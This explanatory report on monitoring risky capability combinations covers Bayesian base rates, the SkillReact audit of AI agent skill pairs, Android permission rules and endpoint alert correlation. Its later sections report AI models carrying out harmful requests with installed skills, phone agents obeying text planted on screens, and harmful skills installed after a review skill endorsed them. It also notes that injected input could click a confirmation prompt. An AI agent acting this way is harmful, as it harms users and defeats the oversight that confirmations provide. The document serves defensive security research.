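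They then kept the request fixed and changed the skills, using six models from other companies. The models complied in 17 of 18 trials with no skills installed, and in 11 of 18 with a pair of skills that matched the forbidden pattern. The models could only write a response, so the experiment measured their willingness to comply, which installing the risky pair did not increase.

*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) reports a very different result. Attacks never succeeded when the agent had only the first of two skills, and succeeded in 1.4 per cent of cases on average when it had only the second. With both skills, the average rose to 33.6 per cent. The results probably differ because Wang and colleagues asked for the harmful act outright, so the models didn't need the skills to know what to do. In the other experiment, the first skill found concrete targets and the second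 acted on them, so the attack relied on passing information from one to the other. Success rates with both skills also varied widely between models. DeepSeek-V4 exceeded 90 per cent, while Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had lower rates than most of the others. A combination can make harmful behaviour more common, but its closure doesn't indicate by how much.

The test is even less informative for an agent with a general command line. Wang and colleagues' rules use eight capabilities: reading files, writing files, sending data over a network, accepting network connections, reading environment settings, starting programs, accessing credentials and collecting system information. An unrestricted command line can provide almost all of these. Every agent with this access matches all ten of the rules' forbidden patterns before the user installs any skills. The matches correctly show what these agents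 could do, but they give a monitor no way to decide which agent to examine first.

The model also cannot directly represent a safeguard. Adding a capability can enlarge the closure but never shrink it, so it can never make an unsafe set safe. Spera acknowledges that the theory covers only such systems and does not directly capture revocable capabilities. Real systems often become safer when a developer adds a safeguard, such as asking the user to confirm a payment. Wang and colleagues note that confirmation prompts and isolation between skills can reduce the risk in practice, though their static test ignores both.

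A designer can work around this by making "able to pay without the user's confirmation" a precondition of the forbidden result. A working confirmation step then removes that precondition and makes the set safe. But somebody has to verify that the step works, because a program with input injection may be able to press "Confirm" itself. In that case the precondition remains and the set is still unsafe.

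## How much suspicion does a combination justify?

A closure shows what a program could do but not how likely the program is to be malicious, and a monitor needs at least a rough estimate of that likelihood before it interrupts someone. That likelihood depends on how common the combination is among malicious programs, how common it is among benign ones, and what share of all programs are malicious.

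### Bayes' rule and the base rate

Bayes' rule combines these quantities. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a case is malicious before the monitor considers the evidence. They come from the base rate, the share of malicious cases among everything the monitor examines. The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the evidence is among malicious cases than among benign ones. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the posterior odds, which take the evidence into account.

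*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates the rule with a medical test. The test gives the right answer for 99 per cent of sick people and 99 per cent of healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. The prior odds of being ill are therefore 1 to 9,999. A positive result is 99 times as common among the sick as among the healthy, so the posterior odds are 99 to 9,999, and a patient who tests positive has about a 1 per cent chance of being ill.

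Axelsson then considers a small computer installation that produces a million audit records a day. He assumes two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so one record in 50,000 belongs to an intrusion. If a detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on only one benign record in 100,000, about two thirds of its alarms are correct. If it catches only 70 per cent of the intrusions, the figure falls to 58 per cent. But if it raises a false alarm on one benign record in 1,000, only about 2 per cent of its alarms are correct, even if it catches every intrusion. He concludes that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector. He found no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, but studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that most would lose faith in a device that was wrong half the time.

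Axelsson's numbers were assumptions, but later measurements show a similar imbalance. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites a study by Yang and colleagues of a real security operations centre, where analysts handle an organisation's alerts. The centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01 per cent were true attacks, or roughly 2 to 13 a day. Another 27 per cent were attempts that compromised nothing. In 49 per cent, the rule had correctly identified behaviour that had a legitimate business reason.

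Analysts can also easily confuse the share of malware that uses a feature with the share of programs using the feature that are malware. According to *Security and Privacy Product Inclusion* (2024), an internal Google analysis from 2022 ranked interacting with apps through an accessibility service second among the ways malware abuses Android. This is a good reason to take such abuse seriously, but it does not show how many accessibility services are malicious. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, describes a closely related error, the prosecutor's fallacy, in which an analyst treats a large likelihood ratio as proof of guilt and forgets the prior odds.

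### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A monitor examines 10,000 programs, of which 20 are malicious. Of the malicious programs, 80 per cent (16) have all three capabilities. Of the 9,980 benign programs, 2 per cent have accessibility automation, 2 per cent input injection and 5 per cent process targeting.

Suppose the three capabilities are independent among benign programs, so that having one makes a program no more likely to have the others. The share of benign programs with all three is then 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.00002, which is 0.2 of a program. An alert on the combination would be right 99 per cent of the time.

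But assistive tools and test tools combine these capabilities by design. If 0.5 per cent of benign programs have all three, that is about 50 programs, and precision (the share of alerts that are correct) falls to 24 per cent.

Now suppose the monitor also looks at how the programs use their capabilities, and finds that some send the contents of banking screens to a server without the user requesting it. If 90 per cent of the malicious programs and 2 per cent of the benign ones do this, precision rises to about 94 per cent.

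| What the monitor knows | Malicious programs that match | Benign programs that match | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20 | 9,980 | 0.2% |
| All three capabilities, assuming independence | 16 | 0.2 | 99% |
| All three capabilities, as tools really hold them | 16 | 50 | 24% |
| All three, and unrequested sending of banking screens | 14.4 | 1 | 94% |

Calculating with odds gives the same results. The prior odds that a program is malicious are 1 to 499. The combination is 160 times more common among malicious programs than benign ones (80 per cent against 0.5 per cent). Among programs that have the combination, sending screens is 45 times more common in malicious ones than in benign ones. Multiplying the prior odds by both ratios gives posterior odds of about 14 to 1. Under independence, the likelihood ratio for the combination alone would have been 40,000 rather than 160.

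The combination raises the probability from 0.2 to 24 per cent, but most of this increase comes from the first capability the monitor finds. Accessibility automation alone multiplies the odds by between 40 and 50. About 200 benign programs have it, and a quarter of those also have the other two capabilities, so finding the other two can multiply the odds by at most four. If the capabilities were independent, finding the other two could multiply the odds by up to 1,000. Capabilities that legitimate tools need together therefore add little evidence once the monitor has found one of them.

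Evidence of use adds much more, but the last alert in the table misses between five and six of the 20 malicious programs, including the four that never held all three capabilities. Its precision also depends on how often benign holders show the same behaviour. For example, an AI phone agent may send a banking screen to a remote language model because the user asked it to check a balance. If the monitor could not tell whether the user had requested this, and 20 per cent of the benign holders did it, precision would fall to 59 per cent.

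### Adding up risk scores

A monitor that adds up points for each suspicious feature makes the same mistake as one that assumes the features are independent, because adding points is equivalent to multiplying likelihood ratios if each point stands for a factor of ten.

At least 80 per cent of the malicious programs in the example have each capability. Separately, the capabilities therefore have likelihood ratios of at least 40, 40 and 16, which correspond to 1.6, 1.6 and 1.2 points. These add up to 4.4 points, or a likelihood ratio of about 25,000, but the correct score for the combination is 2.2 points. A monitor that used the total would report a 98 per cent chance that a program with all three capabilities was malicious, when the true figure was 24 per cent.

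Points chosen by hand have the same problem if each feature always earns the same number. The monitor should either score the combination as a single feature or score each further capability only for the suspicion it adds, given the capabilities already found.

A summed score can still help an analyst decide which programs to examine first, without being read as a probability. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, notes that naive Bayesian classifiers, which assume that features are independent within each class, usually give probabilities too close to 0 or 1 but tend to rank cases correctly. He recommends finding a suitable threshold by experiment. However, the ranking can also be wrong. A program with three features that usually occur together may score higher than one with two features that legitimate software rarely combines, even though the second program may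 deserve more suspicion.

A monitor that flags any program with enough suspicious features from a long list can also flag innocent programs by chance. Pollanen describes a system that checks 1,000 attributes, each of which an innocent person has a 0.5 per cent chance of matching. The chance of matching 15 attributes named in advance is about 3 in 10<sup>35</sup>. But if the system flags anyone who matches any 15 of the 1,000, it will flag about 226 people in a city of a million innocent people. This calculation assumes that the matches are independent. Positive correlation leaves the average number of matches unchanged but makes very high counts more common, which increases the number of false alerts.

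False alerts also affect some groups far more than others. In another of Pollanen's examples, two neighbourhoods each have 100,000 innocent residents, and a system flags anyone who matches at least three of 100 attributes. The probability of matching each attribute is 0.5 per cent for residents of the first neighbourhood and 2 per cent for residents of the second. The system flags about 1,400 people in the first and 32,300 in the second, so a fourfold difference in the probability of matching each attribute produces 23 times as many false alerts. Pollanen has not tested these mathematical models on operational surveillance data, but people who use several assistive tools would probably receive disproportionately many false alerts, like residents of the second neighbourhood.

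### What counts of real apps show

Fratantonio and colleagues' *Cloak and Dagger* paper gives a real example of dependence. Of the 4,455 top Play Store apps it examined, 454 requested permission to draw over other apps and 24 used an accessibility service. If the two were independent, about 2.4 apps would have had both, but 17 did, roughly seven times as many.

About 71 per cent of the apps with an accessibility service also requested the overlay permission, compared with 10 per cent of all the apps. If these apps were all benign and every malicious accessibility service also used overlays, finding the overlay permission in an app that already had an accessibility service would multiply the odds of malice by only 1.4. A monitor that treated the two features as independent would multiply the odds by almost 10. The estimate is based on just 24 apps, so the ratio is uncertain. None of the 24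 was purely for disabled people, and most were security apps.

These counts date from 2017 or earlier, so they predate AI phone agents, and the overlay permission is not one of the three capabilities. In November 2017, Google announced that it would remove apps from the Play Store if they used accessibility services for anything other than helping disabled users. The counts are good evidence that legitimate developers request powerful permissions together, but a monitor should not use them as current rates.

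Diao, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Kindness is a Risky Business*, examined 91,605 Play Store apps collected in 2018 and found accessibility services in 337 of them, or 0.37 per cent. More than half of the 337 had over a million installations, so even a rule that flagged few apps could affect many people. Of the 342 services in these apps, about 59 per cent could retrieve the contents of windows, while 37 per cent could only receive accessibility events. A monitor that treats every accessibility service as the same feature ignores these differences in capability.

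Outside the Play Store, accessibility services were much more common. In *Accessibility Service Utilization Rates in Android Applications Shared on Twitter*, Ichioka, Pouget and colleagues collected 32,068 apps from links people posted in 2018 and found that 3,015 of them (9.4 per cent) used an accessibility service. They submitted every app to VirusTotal, which runs files through many antivirus scanners, and called an app suspicious if at least one scanner flagged it.

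By that definition, 49.8 per cent of all the apps were suspicious, as were 52.8 per cent of those with an accessibility service. The likelihood ratio is about 1.1, far below the 40 to 50 in the invented example. The true ratio may be higher, because one mistaken scanner was enough to make a harmless app count as suspicious. Still, in this collection, the use of an accessibility service was almost no evidence that an app was suspicious. The app's source was more informative. An app from a link on Twitter had roughly even odds of being suspicious before anybody looked at its permissions, so a monitor should base its prior odds on where the user got the app.

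### Detectors tested on the wrong proportions

A detector may be tested on a population very different from the one it will monitor. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked or abnormal AI agents. In the test sets that also contained normal cases, attacks or anomalies made up between 16 and 86 per cent of the samples. Hijackings are likely to be much rarer in actual use.

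The researchers then tested their own detectors on synthetic records of agents' tool calls. One had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning it would give a hijacked session a higher score than a benign one 87.9 per cent of the time. But if 2 per cent of sessions were hijacked, only 7.6 per cent of its alerts would be correct.

Precision also depended on which benign sessions the test included. The detector flagged 11.8 per cent of ordinary benign sessions, but 38.7 per cent of benign sessions that resemble attacks ("hard negatives"). At the same 2 per cent attack rate, its precision was 11.7 per cent when all benign sessions were ordinary and 3.9 per cent when all were hard negatives.

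Assistive tools and test tools are the benign programs that a monitor looking for the three capabilities is most likely to flag by mistake. In the worked example, 0.5 per cent of benign programs held all three. At a rehabilitation clinic or a software testing company, the figure might be 5 per cent. If everything else stayed the same, precision would fall from 24 per cent to about 3 per cent. A supplier that reports a detector's precision should therefore state both the base rate and how many assistive and test tools the test included.

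Elkan proves a formula for correcting a detector's output for a different base rate, assuming that only the proportions of malicious and benign cases change and that the cases within each group stay the same. Suppose a developer trains a detector on equal numbers of malicious and benign programs, and it correctly gives a program a 95 per cent chance of being malicious in that population, or odds of 19 to 1. If only one program in 500 is malicious where the detector is used, the odds become 19 to 499, a probability of less than 4 per cent.

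### When to block, ask or log

Once a monitor has a reasonable estimate of the probability, its response should depend on what the possible errors cost. Elkan's rule is to choose the action with the lowest expected cost. If there are only two actions, and correct decisions cost nothing, the monitor should intervene when the probability of an attack reaches this threshold:

threshold = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed attack)

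If a missed attack does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold for intervening is a 10 per cent probability of attack. It can therefore be right to intervene when a program is probably benign. Elkan gives the example of a bank, which can rationally refuse a large credit card payment that is most likely legitimate. In his illustration, the bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one, because this annoys the customer. It loses the full amount if it approves a fraudulent payment and earns 2 per cent if it approves a legitimate one. The bank should therefore refuse a $50 payment if the probability of fraud is above 23 per cent, but a $1,000 payment if it is above 4 per cent. Similarly, a phone monitor could be set to challenge a tap on less evidence if the tap confirms a large transfer than if it scrolls through a list.

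A monitor often has the third option of asking the user. The figures in this table are also invented. Logging means recording the event and letting the program continue.

| Response | Cost if the program is benign | Cost if the program is malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 0 | 100 |
| Ask | 2 | 40 |
| Block | 50 | 0 |

Asking the user leads to some loss even when the program is malicious, because some victims will approve the action. With these losses, the monitor should log when the probability of malice is below about 3 per cent, ask when it is between 3 and 55 per cent, and block above that. In the worked example, the monitor would log a program it had no evidence about, ask about one that held all three capabilities, and block one that also sent banking screens to a server without a request.

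These boundaries depend heavily on the harm assigned to each outcome. If a disabled person can operate the phone only through the program, the harm from wrongly blocking it might be 1,000 rather than 50. Blocking would then require a probability of about 96 per cent, so at 94 per cent the monitor should ask about a program it would otherwise have blocked. Asking also does little harm only if the monitor can protect the prompt from the program, which might otherwise answer or hide it.

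*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) applies similar reasoning to defences against impersonation. In one example, a defence stops 90 per cent of attacks and lets 99 per cent of benign interactions through. When 1 per cent of interactions are attacks, 47.6 per cent of its interventions are correct. At a base rate of 0.1 per cent, the figure would be about 8 per cent. Whether this is good enough depends on the intervention. Calling a customer back before a high-value transfer may justify more false alarms than blocking routine calls. Checking only at high-value decisions can also improve precision, because attacks may make up a larger share of those decisions than of all interactions.

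Another compromise is to wait before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* observes that acting on every signal is costly because so many are false, while ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It analyses "waiting-time policies", which let the defender delay acting on a signal. Waiting gives a monitor time to gather evidence of use, which made such a difference in the worked example, but it also gives an attacker time. The Taiwanese trojan gained its permissions within tens of seconds, so a monitor that waited would need to hold back new permissions and payments in the meantime.

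## What happens when monitors flag forbidden combinations?

A forbidden combination is a group of capabilities that a rule flags only when they occur together. Two research groups have tested such rules on real software, one on Android apps in 2009 and the other on packages for AI agents in 2026, and then checked how many of the flags pointed to a real danger. Neither set of rules covered accessibility automation or input injection, so the error rates do not transfer directly to a monitor of those capabilities, though the causes of the errors probably do.

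### Kirin and its nine rules

*On Lightweight Mobile Phone Application Certification* (Enck, Ongtang and McDaniel, 2009) describes Kirin, a security service for Android. When a user installed an app, Kirin compared the permissions in the app's manifest with nine rules. The check was fast because Kirin did not analyse the app's code or monitor it as it ran.

To write the rules, the researchers considered what an attacker might want from a phone, such as the microphone, the user's location or text messages, and worked out which permissions a malicious app would need to misuse each one. One rule forbade a single debugging permission. Most of the others forbade two or three permissions together.

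One rule, meant to stop apps from eavesdropping on phone calls, forbade an app from having permission to monitor the phone's state, record audio and use the internet all at once. An eavesdropper needs all three to detect when a call begins, record it and send the recording out. Each permission is ordinary by itself, since a game may pause when a call comes in, a dictation app has to record, and most apps use the internet.

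To prevent secret location tracking, another rule forbade apps from combining location access, internet access and permission to start when the phone starts. A map app needs a location and a connection, but its user opens it when they want directions. Someone tracking a victim cannot count on the victim opening the app, so it has to start by itself. The researchers wrote this rule twice, once for precise and once for approximate location.

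The researchers then ran Kirin on 311 of the most popular apps in the official Android Market, the predecessor of the Play Store. The rules flagged ten of them, or about 3 per cent. Five had functions dangerous enough that the researchers advised extreme caution in installing them. The other five had the same kinds of permissions but needed them for a reasonable purpose. A walkie-talkie app, for example, has to record sound and send it over the internet, and has good reason to detect incoming calls.

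Half of the flags were therefore on legitimate apps, but a sample of ten apps is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about a fifth to about four fifths. The test also covered only popular apps, so it measured how often the rules would interrupt ordinary users, not how much malware they would catch.

The manifest gave Kirin an accurate list of what an app could do, even if the app never used some of the permissions. Android enforces its permissions, so an app without permission to record audio normally can't record any. Later systems have often lacked this advantage.

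Fixed rules also become outdated. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Evolving Permission Usage in Android Apps* (2025) found that the permissions requested by benign and malicious apps shifted between 2019 and 2023, and that some malicious apps requested fewer. A rule that matches only when an app requests three permissions will miss a malicious app that requests two of them. *Android permissions* (Sarma, Li and colleagues, 2012) explored a more flexible approach that considers an app's category as well as its permissions. Location access is less suspicious in a map app than in a torch app, but Kirin's rules treated the two alike.

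### SkillReact and 211,575 pairs of skills

Kirin checked one app at a time. An AI agent usually has several installed skills available in the same session, so the relevant capabilities are those of all the skills combined. Wang and colleagues built SkillReact to measure how often individually harmless skills form a forbidden combination when installed together. They took the idea of checking programs in pairs from Android research, where a system called MR-Droid had analysed 13 million pairs of apps.

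The researchers tried to download all 5,128 skills they found in ClawHub, a public registry, and obtained 1,520. They blame at least some of the failures on faults in their download tool. They did not test the assumption that the missing skills resemble the others.

SkillReact then labelled each skill with the eight capabilities described earlier, such as reading files or starting programs, by searching its code and written instructions for telltale phrases. Its rules were ten forbidden combinations. Of the 1,520 skills, 869 (57 per cent) matched at least one combination on their own. The researchers set these aside because a scanner that checks one skill at a time could already find them. The remaining 651 skills form 211,575 pairs, of which SkillReact flagged 47,075 (22.25 per cent).

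A skill passed if its own labels matched none of the ten combinations. It could still have been malicious or badly written in some other way, and a skill that failed was not necessarily dangerous.

The table lists the ten combinations. A "hit" is one pair matching one combination, and the last column shows how many of 20 sampled hits a human auditor accepted as real risks. The pairs add up to more than 47,075 because one pair can match several combinations.

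| Combination | Capabilities required | Severity | Pairs flagged | Valid hits out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | Read files, outgoing network access | High | 33,708 | 2 |
| Environment exfiltration | Read environment settings, outgoing network access | High | 17,808 | 5 |
| Credential theft | Access credentials, outgoing network access | Critical | 13,568 | 5 |
| Lethal trifecta | Access credentials, read files, outgoing network access | Critical | 6,996 | 5 |
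| System reconnaissance | Collect system information, outgoing network access | Medium | 2,968 | 3 |
| Privilege escalation | Read environment settings, start programs | High | 1,176 | 9 |
| Persistent backdoor | Write files, start programs | High | 1,022 | 5 |
| Dropper | Outgoing network access, write files, start programs | Critical | 797 | 2 |
| Lateral movement | Access credentials, outgoing network access, start programs | Critical | 779 | 2 |
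| Reverse shell | Incoming network access, start programs | Critical | 56 | 1 |

Forbidden combinations are named after attacks, but the skills that match them are usually mundane. In one of the researchers' examples, a user installs a skill that reads their expenses alongside a productivity skill that connects to the internet. The pair matches data exfiltration because together they could read a private file and send it somewhere.

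Each of the three longest combinations contains a shorter one that is also on the list, so deleting those three would not change the number of flagged pairs. The other seven are the minimal unsafe sets, and each has two members. The restriction to pairs is therefore less serious than it first appears, because any larger group of skills that matches one of the ten rules must contain a single skill or pair that also matches one. That would not be true of a rule that required accessibility automation, input injection and process targeting together.

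### Why most flags involve the network

Seven of the ten combinations include outgoing network access, and 70.5 per cent of the 1,520 skills have it. When Wang and colleagues removed the detector for this capability, the share of flagged pairs fell by 92 per cent. Removing the detector for file reading reduced the share by 44 per cent. Removing any one of the other six detectors changed it by less than one percentage point.

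Pairing gives common capabilities even more weight. If a registry contained 100 skills that could only read files and 100 that could only use the network, the data exfiltration rule would flag 10,000 pairs. All of those flags would reflect the same two ordinary facts about the registry rather than 10,000 separate discoveries. One skill wrongly labelled as a file reader would add 100 false flags, one for each networked skill.

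Wrong labels were common. The detectors cannot always distinguish a skill that does something from one that only mentions it, so a statement such as "no API keys needed" can count as evidence that a skill accesses credentials. About 9 per cent of all matched evidence was close to a negative word like "no" or "not", as was 26 per cent of the evidence that a skill starts programs.

As a further check, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 relabel 50 of the skills and compared the two sets of labels using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa averaged only 0.17 across the eight capabilities. It was highest for outgoing network access, at 0.50, but for file reading it was 0.03, barely better than chance. Sonnet can make mistakes too, so a low score doesn't show which labels were wrong. Still, file reading is half of the data exfiltration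 rule, which produced the most hits, and the weakness of that label may help explain why so few of those hits held up in the audit.

### The audit

Wang and colleagues drew 20 hits at random for each combination, 200 in all, to estimate how many hits were real. A simple random sample of 200 would have contained about 85 data exfiltration hits and probably no reverse shells.

Two language models from different companies, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, first assessed each hit using the instructions of both skills and the evidence behind the labels. A human auditor then reviewed all 200 cases. The auditor could reject a hit as invalid if a label was wrong, or if the capabilities were real but no plausible use of the two skills would lead to the harm.

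The auditor accepted 39 of the 200 sampled hits as real risks. The sample contained equal numbers from rare and common combinations, so the researchers weighted each result by that combination's share of all 78,878 hits. They estimated that 18.2 per cent of all hits were real risks, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 11.3 to 27.4 per cent.

The overall estimate depends heavily on a few decisions. Data exfiltration accounts for almost 43 per cent of all hits, and its validity estimate is based on two accepted cases out of 20. One more accepted case would have raised the overall estimate by about two percentage points. Privilege escalation had by far the best result, with nine of 20 cases accepted, but it is so rare that it hardly affects the total.

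The audit is also open to bias because a single person made the final judgments after seeing both models' verdicts. The models agreed on 159 hits, accepting 16 and rejecting 143, and the auditor upheld all of these verdicts. The models may have been right each time, but an auditor inclined to trust them would have produced the same result. The auditor's judgment made a large difference where the models disagreed. Of all 200 hits, Sonnet accepted 21, GPT-5.5 accepted 52 and the auditor accepted 39. The researchers acknowledge this bias and recommend adding a second auditor who records a judgment before seeing the models' answers.

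If 18.2 per cent of all the hits are valid, there are about 14,400 valid hits. The number of risky pairs is less certain because a pair can have several valid hits. If each pair's hits are either all valid or all invalid, about 4 per cent of the 211,575 pairs are risky, compared with the 22.25 per cent that SkillReact flagged. The share would be highest, at about 6.8 per cent, if every valid hit belonged to a different pair.

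Validity in this audit also differs from precision in the earlier worked example, which was the share of flagged programs that were malicious. A valid hit means that an agent with both skills could plausibly cause the harm, even if neither developer intended it and no one has done it.

### Whether models acted on the combinations

The second half of the study examined whether AI models would use such capabilities to carry out a harmful request, and the results varied greatly between models. Given the same request and the same three pairs of skills, three models from outside Anthropic complied in all nine of their trials, while Qwen3.7-max complied fully in only one. The Claude models ranged from Haiku 4.5, which attempted every step each time, to Sonnet 4.6, which always refused.

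A model's behaviour also depended on how the researchers presented the task. In one set of 81 trials, they described the capabilities in the abstract instead of supplying real skills. The models attempted a forbidden action in 17 of these, and Sonnet 4.6 accounted for ten, more than Haiku 4.5 and an older Opus model combined. When the researchers supplied the text of real skills, Sonnet made no attempts in 80 trials. Haiku, by contrast, made an attempt in all 39 trials in which the researchers asked it directly to download and run a program, but in none of the 24 that used shorter skills and other combinations. A monitor therefore can't give each model a fixed score for how likely it is to misuse a combination.

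In the 81 trials, the models never made a forbidden attempt when the request arrived as injected text. This is reassuring only for this set-up, because the phone agents that Deivasigamani and colleagues studied obeyed text planted on a screen.

The clearest evidence about the combinations themselves comes from Wang and colleagues' control experiment, described earlier, which kept the request fixed and changed only the skills. Compliance fell from 17 of 18 trials with no skills installed to 11 of 18 with a flagged pair. But it fell about as much, to 11 or 12 of 18, with an unrelated pair or with only one skill from the flagged pair.

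The flagged pair was therefore no more likely to lead to compliance than two skills unrelated to the request. The experiment does not explain why compliance was highest without any skills, and the difference may not mean much, since each model had only three trials per condition. The combination determined which capabilities were available to an agent, but whether the agent would use them depended on the model and the request.

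### Good for choosing what to examine, weak for blocking

Rules over capability sets are quick to check and easy to explain. SkillReact's proposed installation check takes less than a millisecond, even against the whole collection of 1,520 skills. For each flag, the system records which capability came from which skill, along with the file and text that triggered the label. A reviewer who opens the file and finds "no API keys needed" can dismiss the flag in seconds. A risk score from a trained classifier would not usually give the reviewer such an obvious place to look.

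This makes the rules useful for deciding what to examine first. A reviewer could expect nearly half of the 1,176 privilege escalation hits to be real risks, but only about one in ten of the data exfiltration hits. The audit suggests that reviewers could also easily shorten the queue by skipping hits that both models rejected. This would have removed 143 hits and left 57, including all 39 that the auditor accepted. About two thirds of the remaining hits would then have been valid, if the auditor was right to agree with the models.

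A match is a much weaker reason to block software. Wang and colleagues propose that the check should block an installation if it creates a new critical combination, and show a warning for the other combinations. But severity describes how bad the harm would be, not how likely the match is to be real. At the audited rates, only about 24 per cent of hits on the five critical combinations would be valid, weighted by how common each combination is, so the check would usually be wrong when it blocked an installation. Privilege escalation would produce only a warning, even though its hits are the most reliable.

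Blocking may still be right when the possible harm is large enough, by the cost rule discussed earlier. But the 24 per cent is the chance that the danger is plausible, so the chance of an actual attack must be lower. Blocking always harms a user who needs the skill. For a combination that most legitimate users need, asking for confirmation or limiting what the skills can exchange would usually do less harm.

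A different problem with warnings is their number. Someone who installed ten of the 651 individually safe skills at random would have 45 pairs. On average, about ten of these would be flagged and fewer than two would be real risks. People don't choose skills at random, but this gives a sense of scale. The proposed check reduces the number of warnings by reporting a combination only if the skills already installed did not match it. But after a user accepts one data exfiltration warning, the check never warns about that combination again, even if a later skill creates a much more dangerous pair. Since 57 per cent of the skills match some combination by themselves, many users would reach this point quickly.

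The main argument for the rules is that they reveal risks that inspecting single skills cannot. Each of the 47,075 flagged pairs consists of two skills that passed on their own, so applying the same rules to each skill separately would have found none of the roughly 14,400 valid hits. This illustrates Spera's theorem that the union of safe sets can be unsafe. Wang and colleagues therefore offer their check as an addition to single-skill scanning and isolation. They also suggest that keeping capabilities apart may work better than detection. For instance, an agent could ask the user before passing data from a file-reading skill to an unrelated skill with network access.

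This argument is sound but incomplete. A false alarm rate of four in five would be unacceptable for automatic blocking, but it may be tolerable for a reviewer with no other way to find the remaining fifth. How much the reviewer gains depends on whether the combinations lead to harm in practice, and the evidence on that is mixed. The control experiment found no effect from the flagged pair, while *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* found far more harm with two skills than with either one. In that study, spelling out how to use both skills raised the average success rate only slightly, from 33.6 per cent with neutrally worded tasks to 35.9 per cent, so the risk did not depend on somebody asking for the harmful sequence.

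The same study also found that skills can interact harmfully without forming any forbidden combination, a danger that rules over capability sets would miss. The researchers asked five models to install a harmful skill. On average, the installation succeeded in 1.1 per cent of trials without an endorsement and in 83.9 per cent when a security-review skill had first approved it. The review skill added none of the capabilities that the installation needed, only a favourable opinion, which no list of permissions or capabilities would include. These tests took place in simulated environments, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere.

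A monitor can flag combinations more precisely by checking whether data can pass from one skill to the next. In *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that attacks worked in 85.6 per cent of tests on combinations selected by tracing data flow, compared with 16.5 per cent for combinations selected by coarse risk labels.

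## How do endpoint detection systems connect separate signals?

Tracing connections can also help with alerts from endpoint detection and response (EDR) tools. Each alert concerns a single action, which is often harmless, and an analyst has to work out which alerts belong together. In *Tactical Provenance Analysis for Endpoint Detection and Response Systems*, Hassan, Bates and Marino (2020) measured this problem in one company and built RapSheet, a system that connects alerts by cause.

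### Alert fatigue

The researchers collected a week of data from 34 computers at the security company Symantec, which members of a product development team were using for browsing, programming and other routine work. Symantec's EDR tool checked events against 67 rules based on MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. During the week, the researchers and a team of security experts simulated attacks on three of the machines. Two simulations copied known hacking groups, and the third searched for documents and sent them out. The tool raised 58,096 alerts, but only 1,104 of them (1.9 per cent) concerned the simulated attacks.

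Many ATT&CK rules also match ordinary behaviour, such as deleting a file. Hassan and colleagues examined the ten techniques that 93 known attack groups used most often and judged six of them benign in isolation. One was launching PowerShell, a Windows tool for running commands and scripts, which can happen during normal use of Chrome or Firefox. Rule writers try to miss as few attacks as possible, which causes many false alarms.

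This leads to alert fatigue, in which analysts receive so many alerts that they ignore some and investigate others poorly. Checking even one alert can take a long time, because the analyst has to search the logs and reconstruct by hand what happened before and after it. One of the simulated attacks, modelled on the group APT29, left a trail of 2,342 events.

### From alerts to a ranked sequence

RapSheet automates this reconstruction with a provenance graph, which records which processes, files and connections affected one another. Suppose a word processor starts a script, the script writes a file, and a second program opens the file. The graph links all four and records the time of each event. An analyst can follow the links backward from an alert to find its cause, or forward to find its consequences.

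The system also uses the tactics in ATT&CK. A technique describes how an attacker does something, while a tactic describes why, such as running code, exploring the victim's system or sending data out. The catalogue arranges the tactics roughly in the order in which an attack proceeds. RapSheet works as follows:

1. It builds the provenance graph for each computer and marks every link that matches an ATT&CK rule. Each marked link is an alert.
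2. It looks for starting points, which are processes that caused an alert and have no earlier alert in their history.
3. From each starting point it follows the graph forward, keeps the paths that lead to further alerts and discards the rest.
4. It arranges the remaining alerts by time and finds the longest series whose tactics follow the order of an attack. The series may skip alerts that don't fit.
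5. It scores the series and ranks it against all the others.

The score of a single alert comes mainly from ratings that MITRE publishes for attack patterns. Severity and likelihood of success each have a value from 1 to 5:

alert score = 2 × severity + likelihood

A technique with medium ratings for both therefore scores 2 × 3 + 3 = 9, and the maximum is 15. Severity counts double because RapSheet is meant to detect attackers with enough resources to succeed at difficult techniques. A sequence's score is the product of its alerts' scores.

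### An example with three alerts

The scores in this example are invented. One morning, an EDR tool raises three alerts on the same computer. A script ran (6 points), a program listed the contents of a shared folder (9 points), and a program sent a compressed file to an outside server (11 points).

The alerts may be unrelated, for example if a software update ran the script, an inventory tool listed the folder, and a backup program sent the file. The graph then has no path between the alerts, so RapSheet produces three sequences of one alert each.

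Alternatively, an email attachment started the script, which listed the folder, compressed the contents and sent them away. All three alerts trace back to the attachment and follow the order of an attack, so they form one sequence.

| What happened | Sequences | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Three unrelated programs caused the alerts | Three, with one alert each | 6, 9 and 11 |
| One script caused all three | One, with three alerts | 6 × 9 × 11 = 594 |
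| One script caused all three actions, but no rule matched the folder listing | One, with two alerts | 6 × 11 = 66 |

A monitor that only added the points would get 26 in both of the first two cases. The order of the alerts also matters. If a maintenance program sent a file, listed a folder, then ran a script, the alerts would share a cause but appear in the reverse order of an attack. The longest matching series would contain one alert, and the score would be 11.

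Like the summed risk scores discussed earlier, these products can rank cases but are not probabilities.

### How well the ranking worked

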